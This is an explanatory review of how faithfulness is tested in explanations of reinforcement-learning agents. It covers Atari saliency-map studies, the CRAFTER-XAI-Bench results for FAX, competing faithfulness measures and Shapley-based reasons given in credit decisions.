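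The third claim was that the agent notices enemies when they come close. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency was statistically significant for two of the five enemies, but with opposite signs (0.12 and −0.28). When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.04 and none was significant.

None of the three claims held up as stated. Atrey and colleagues devised these claims themselves after watching for interesting or popular behaviour, so the result doesn't estimate how many of the 46 published claims are false. The experiments also test what people infer from maps more than the maps themselves. For example, the Breakout agent may have learned to use tunnels on only one side of the screen, in which case a faithful map should fade when the tunnel moves. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency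 maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but can't establish them without other evidence. None of the case studies uses the maps' totals, so they don't test completeness.

### Testing what an explanation predicts

CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, a more recent test than the Atari studies, comes from *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* and scores explanations that a language model writes in plain language. Each of its 41 scenarios has one of the three Crafter policies, a state and a user's question, such as why the agent crafts a pickaxe instead of a sword. Because the policies differ, general knowledge of the game isn't enough to score well.

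The same language model also serves as the evaluator and derives five predictions from each explanation. Each prediction pairs a change to the state with the action the agent should then take. The program makes each change, runs the policy and counts the correct predictions. For example, if the explanation is that the agent crafts a stone pickaxe because it is searching for iron, one could remove the iron from the state and see whether the agent still makes the pickaxe.

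The study's own method, FAX, tests claims against the policy before including them in the final explanation. Its average score was 0.46, compared with 0.20 for the best alternative:

| Source of the explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| Language model without any explainers | 0.14 |
| Language model with explainers, following a fixed workflow | 0.17 |
| The same, with a general review of its draft | 0.18 |
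| Output of the explainers, shown directly | 0.20 |
| FAX | 0.46 |

The explainers included SHAP, whose attributions are meant to add up to the output. Giving the language model these explainers raised its score by only 0.03, about as much as scores varied between runs. This suggests that complete attributions help little when a language model interprets them without checking. The experiment didn't test SHAP alone, though, because the model had three other tools, and it may have misread the numbers.

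A separate comparison on identical drafts supports the view that the improvement came from testing claims. FAX scored 0.22 higher than the general review (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28) and did better in 34 of the 41 scenarios. But no control let another method make as many extra queries to the policy without aiming them at particular claims. FAX also checks its claims by editing states, which is similar to how the benchmark scores them. FAX used about 38,700 tokens per question, compared with 14,900 for the fixed workflow without verification.

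The choice of task affected these results too. On three well-known datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, a language model without explainers scored 0.74, slightly above FAX at 0.70 (guessing would score 0.5). The researchers then removed each model's most important feature and retrained it. On the new models, FAX scored 0.71, while the language model alone fell to 0.68 in the paper's text and 0.60 in its table. Some of the language model's original success probably came from knowledge of the subject rather than of the model being explained. The randomization test had a similar problem with handwritten digits.

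The Crafter score doesn't test completeness, because the explanations contain no total to check. It doesn't test coverage either. The predictions are based on the claims in an explanation, so an explanation with a few simple, correct claims could score well while omitting most of what drives the policy. The benchmark has a separate rating for informativeness, but a language model assigns it without a list of the features the policy uses. The researchers also didn't test whether the explanations help people predict the agent's behavior.

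Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) also score explanations by prediction. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, they test whether a language model can use an explanation to predict the goals and actions of simulated vehicles, although those vehicles plan by search and aren't trained agents. They call the lack of a standard way to evaluate explanations one of the field's main obstacles.

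### Why the tests disagree

The developers of Grad-CAM++, a saliency method, had already warned that the usual measures of faithfulness need not correlate with what actually drives a network's decision, as Maier and colleagues point out. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, analyse why such measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They write each measure as a combination of three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They describe eight measures this way and sort them into three families:

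- Correspondence: the attributions should predict or track changes in the output.
- Dependence: altering the highlighted features should change the output.
- Retained support: the highlighted features should be enough to keep the output high, or altering the others should leave it unchanged. The insertion test belongs here.

Retained support and dependence can conflict, as the braking agent with a camera and a radar shows. Suppose its Q-value for braking is 4 if either sensor detects an obstacle, plus 1 if the car is moving fast. Both sensors detect an obstacle and the car is moving fast, so the Q-value is 5. Explanation A highlights the camera and explanation B highlights speed. Keeping only the camera preserves 4 of the 5, while keeping only speed preserves 1, so A is better on retained support. But removing the camera changes nothing, because the radar still detects the obstacle, while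 removing speed lowers the Q-value to 4, so B is better on dependence.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the two measures test different claims and that neither is a faulty version of the other. Highlighting a feature could mean that the output depends on it or that it is enough to produce the output, and the highlighting alone doesn't show which. Researchers have to decide which meaning suits the explanation's purpose and choose the measure to match. I find this convincing for the Atari results, where the best explainer depended on whether one wanted to explain a value or a choice.

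Their scheme also shows that completeness is a weak test, because it amounts to a correspondence measure with a single comparison, in which we remove every feature at once. We can add comparisons in which we remove one feature at a time. For the small agent's Q(left), removing position lowers the output by 3, removing velocity lowers it by 1 and removing colour has no effect.

| Explainer | Shares of position, velocity, colour | Squared error, all removed at once | Total squared error, one removed at a time |
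|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 2.5, 0.5, 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gradient times input | 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal split | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 5 |

Gradient times input perfectly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, even though it fails the completeness check. Equal split passes the check, but its predictions are the least accurate. Shapley values also have some error because they split the product of position and velocity between the two features, although removing either one eliminates the whole product.

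This conflict can affect people who apply for credit. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with the largest Shapley values. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally between credit history and credit use, giving each 2, so a notice with two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the factors in the notice. If the figure for credit use were a mistake, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

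Ranking reasons by the effect of correcting each one alone can also fail. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither gets any credit. Shanklin and colleagues leave open which rule lenders should use.

The analysis covers tests that alter the input of a fixed prediction model. It does not cover parameter randomization, which alters the model itself, or tests of an agent's return over a whole episode, where a changed action also changes what the agent observes next.

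### Whether explainers that pass the checks do better

None of these studies tested whether explainers that satisfy completeness or coverage explain an agent better than those that don't. The experiments by Engelhardt and colleagues give some indirect evidence. They used SHAP throughout, and its importance scores closely matched the effect of hiding a feature in Swimmer but hardly matched it at all in Hopper. Something other than completeness must account for the difference.

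A direct comparison would need a test that uses the sizes of the shares as well as their order. Researchers could remove many different groups of features from an agent's input and measure how closely each explainer's shares predict the change in each Q-value. Because gray squares affected the Atari scores, every explainer and the test itself would have to remove features in the same way. To test coverage, researchers could train agents on tasks where the useful features are known, confirm by intervention which ones each agent uses, and count how many of those never appear in the explanations. The small version of Mastermind would be a good place to start, because exact Shapley values are available for comparison.
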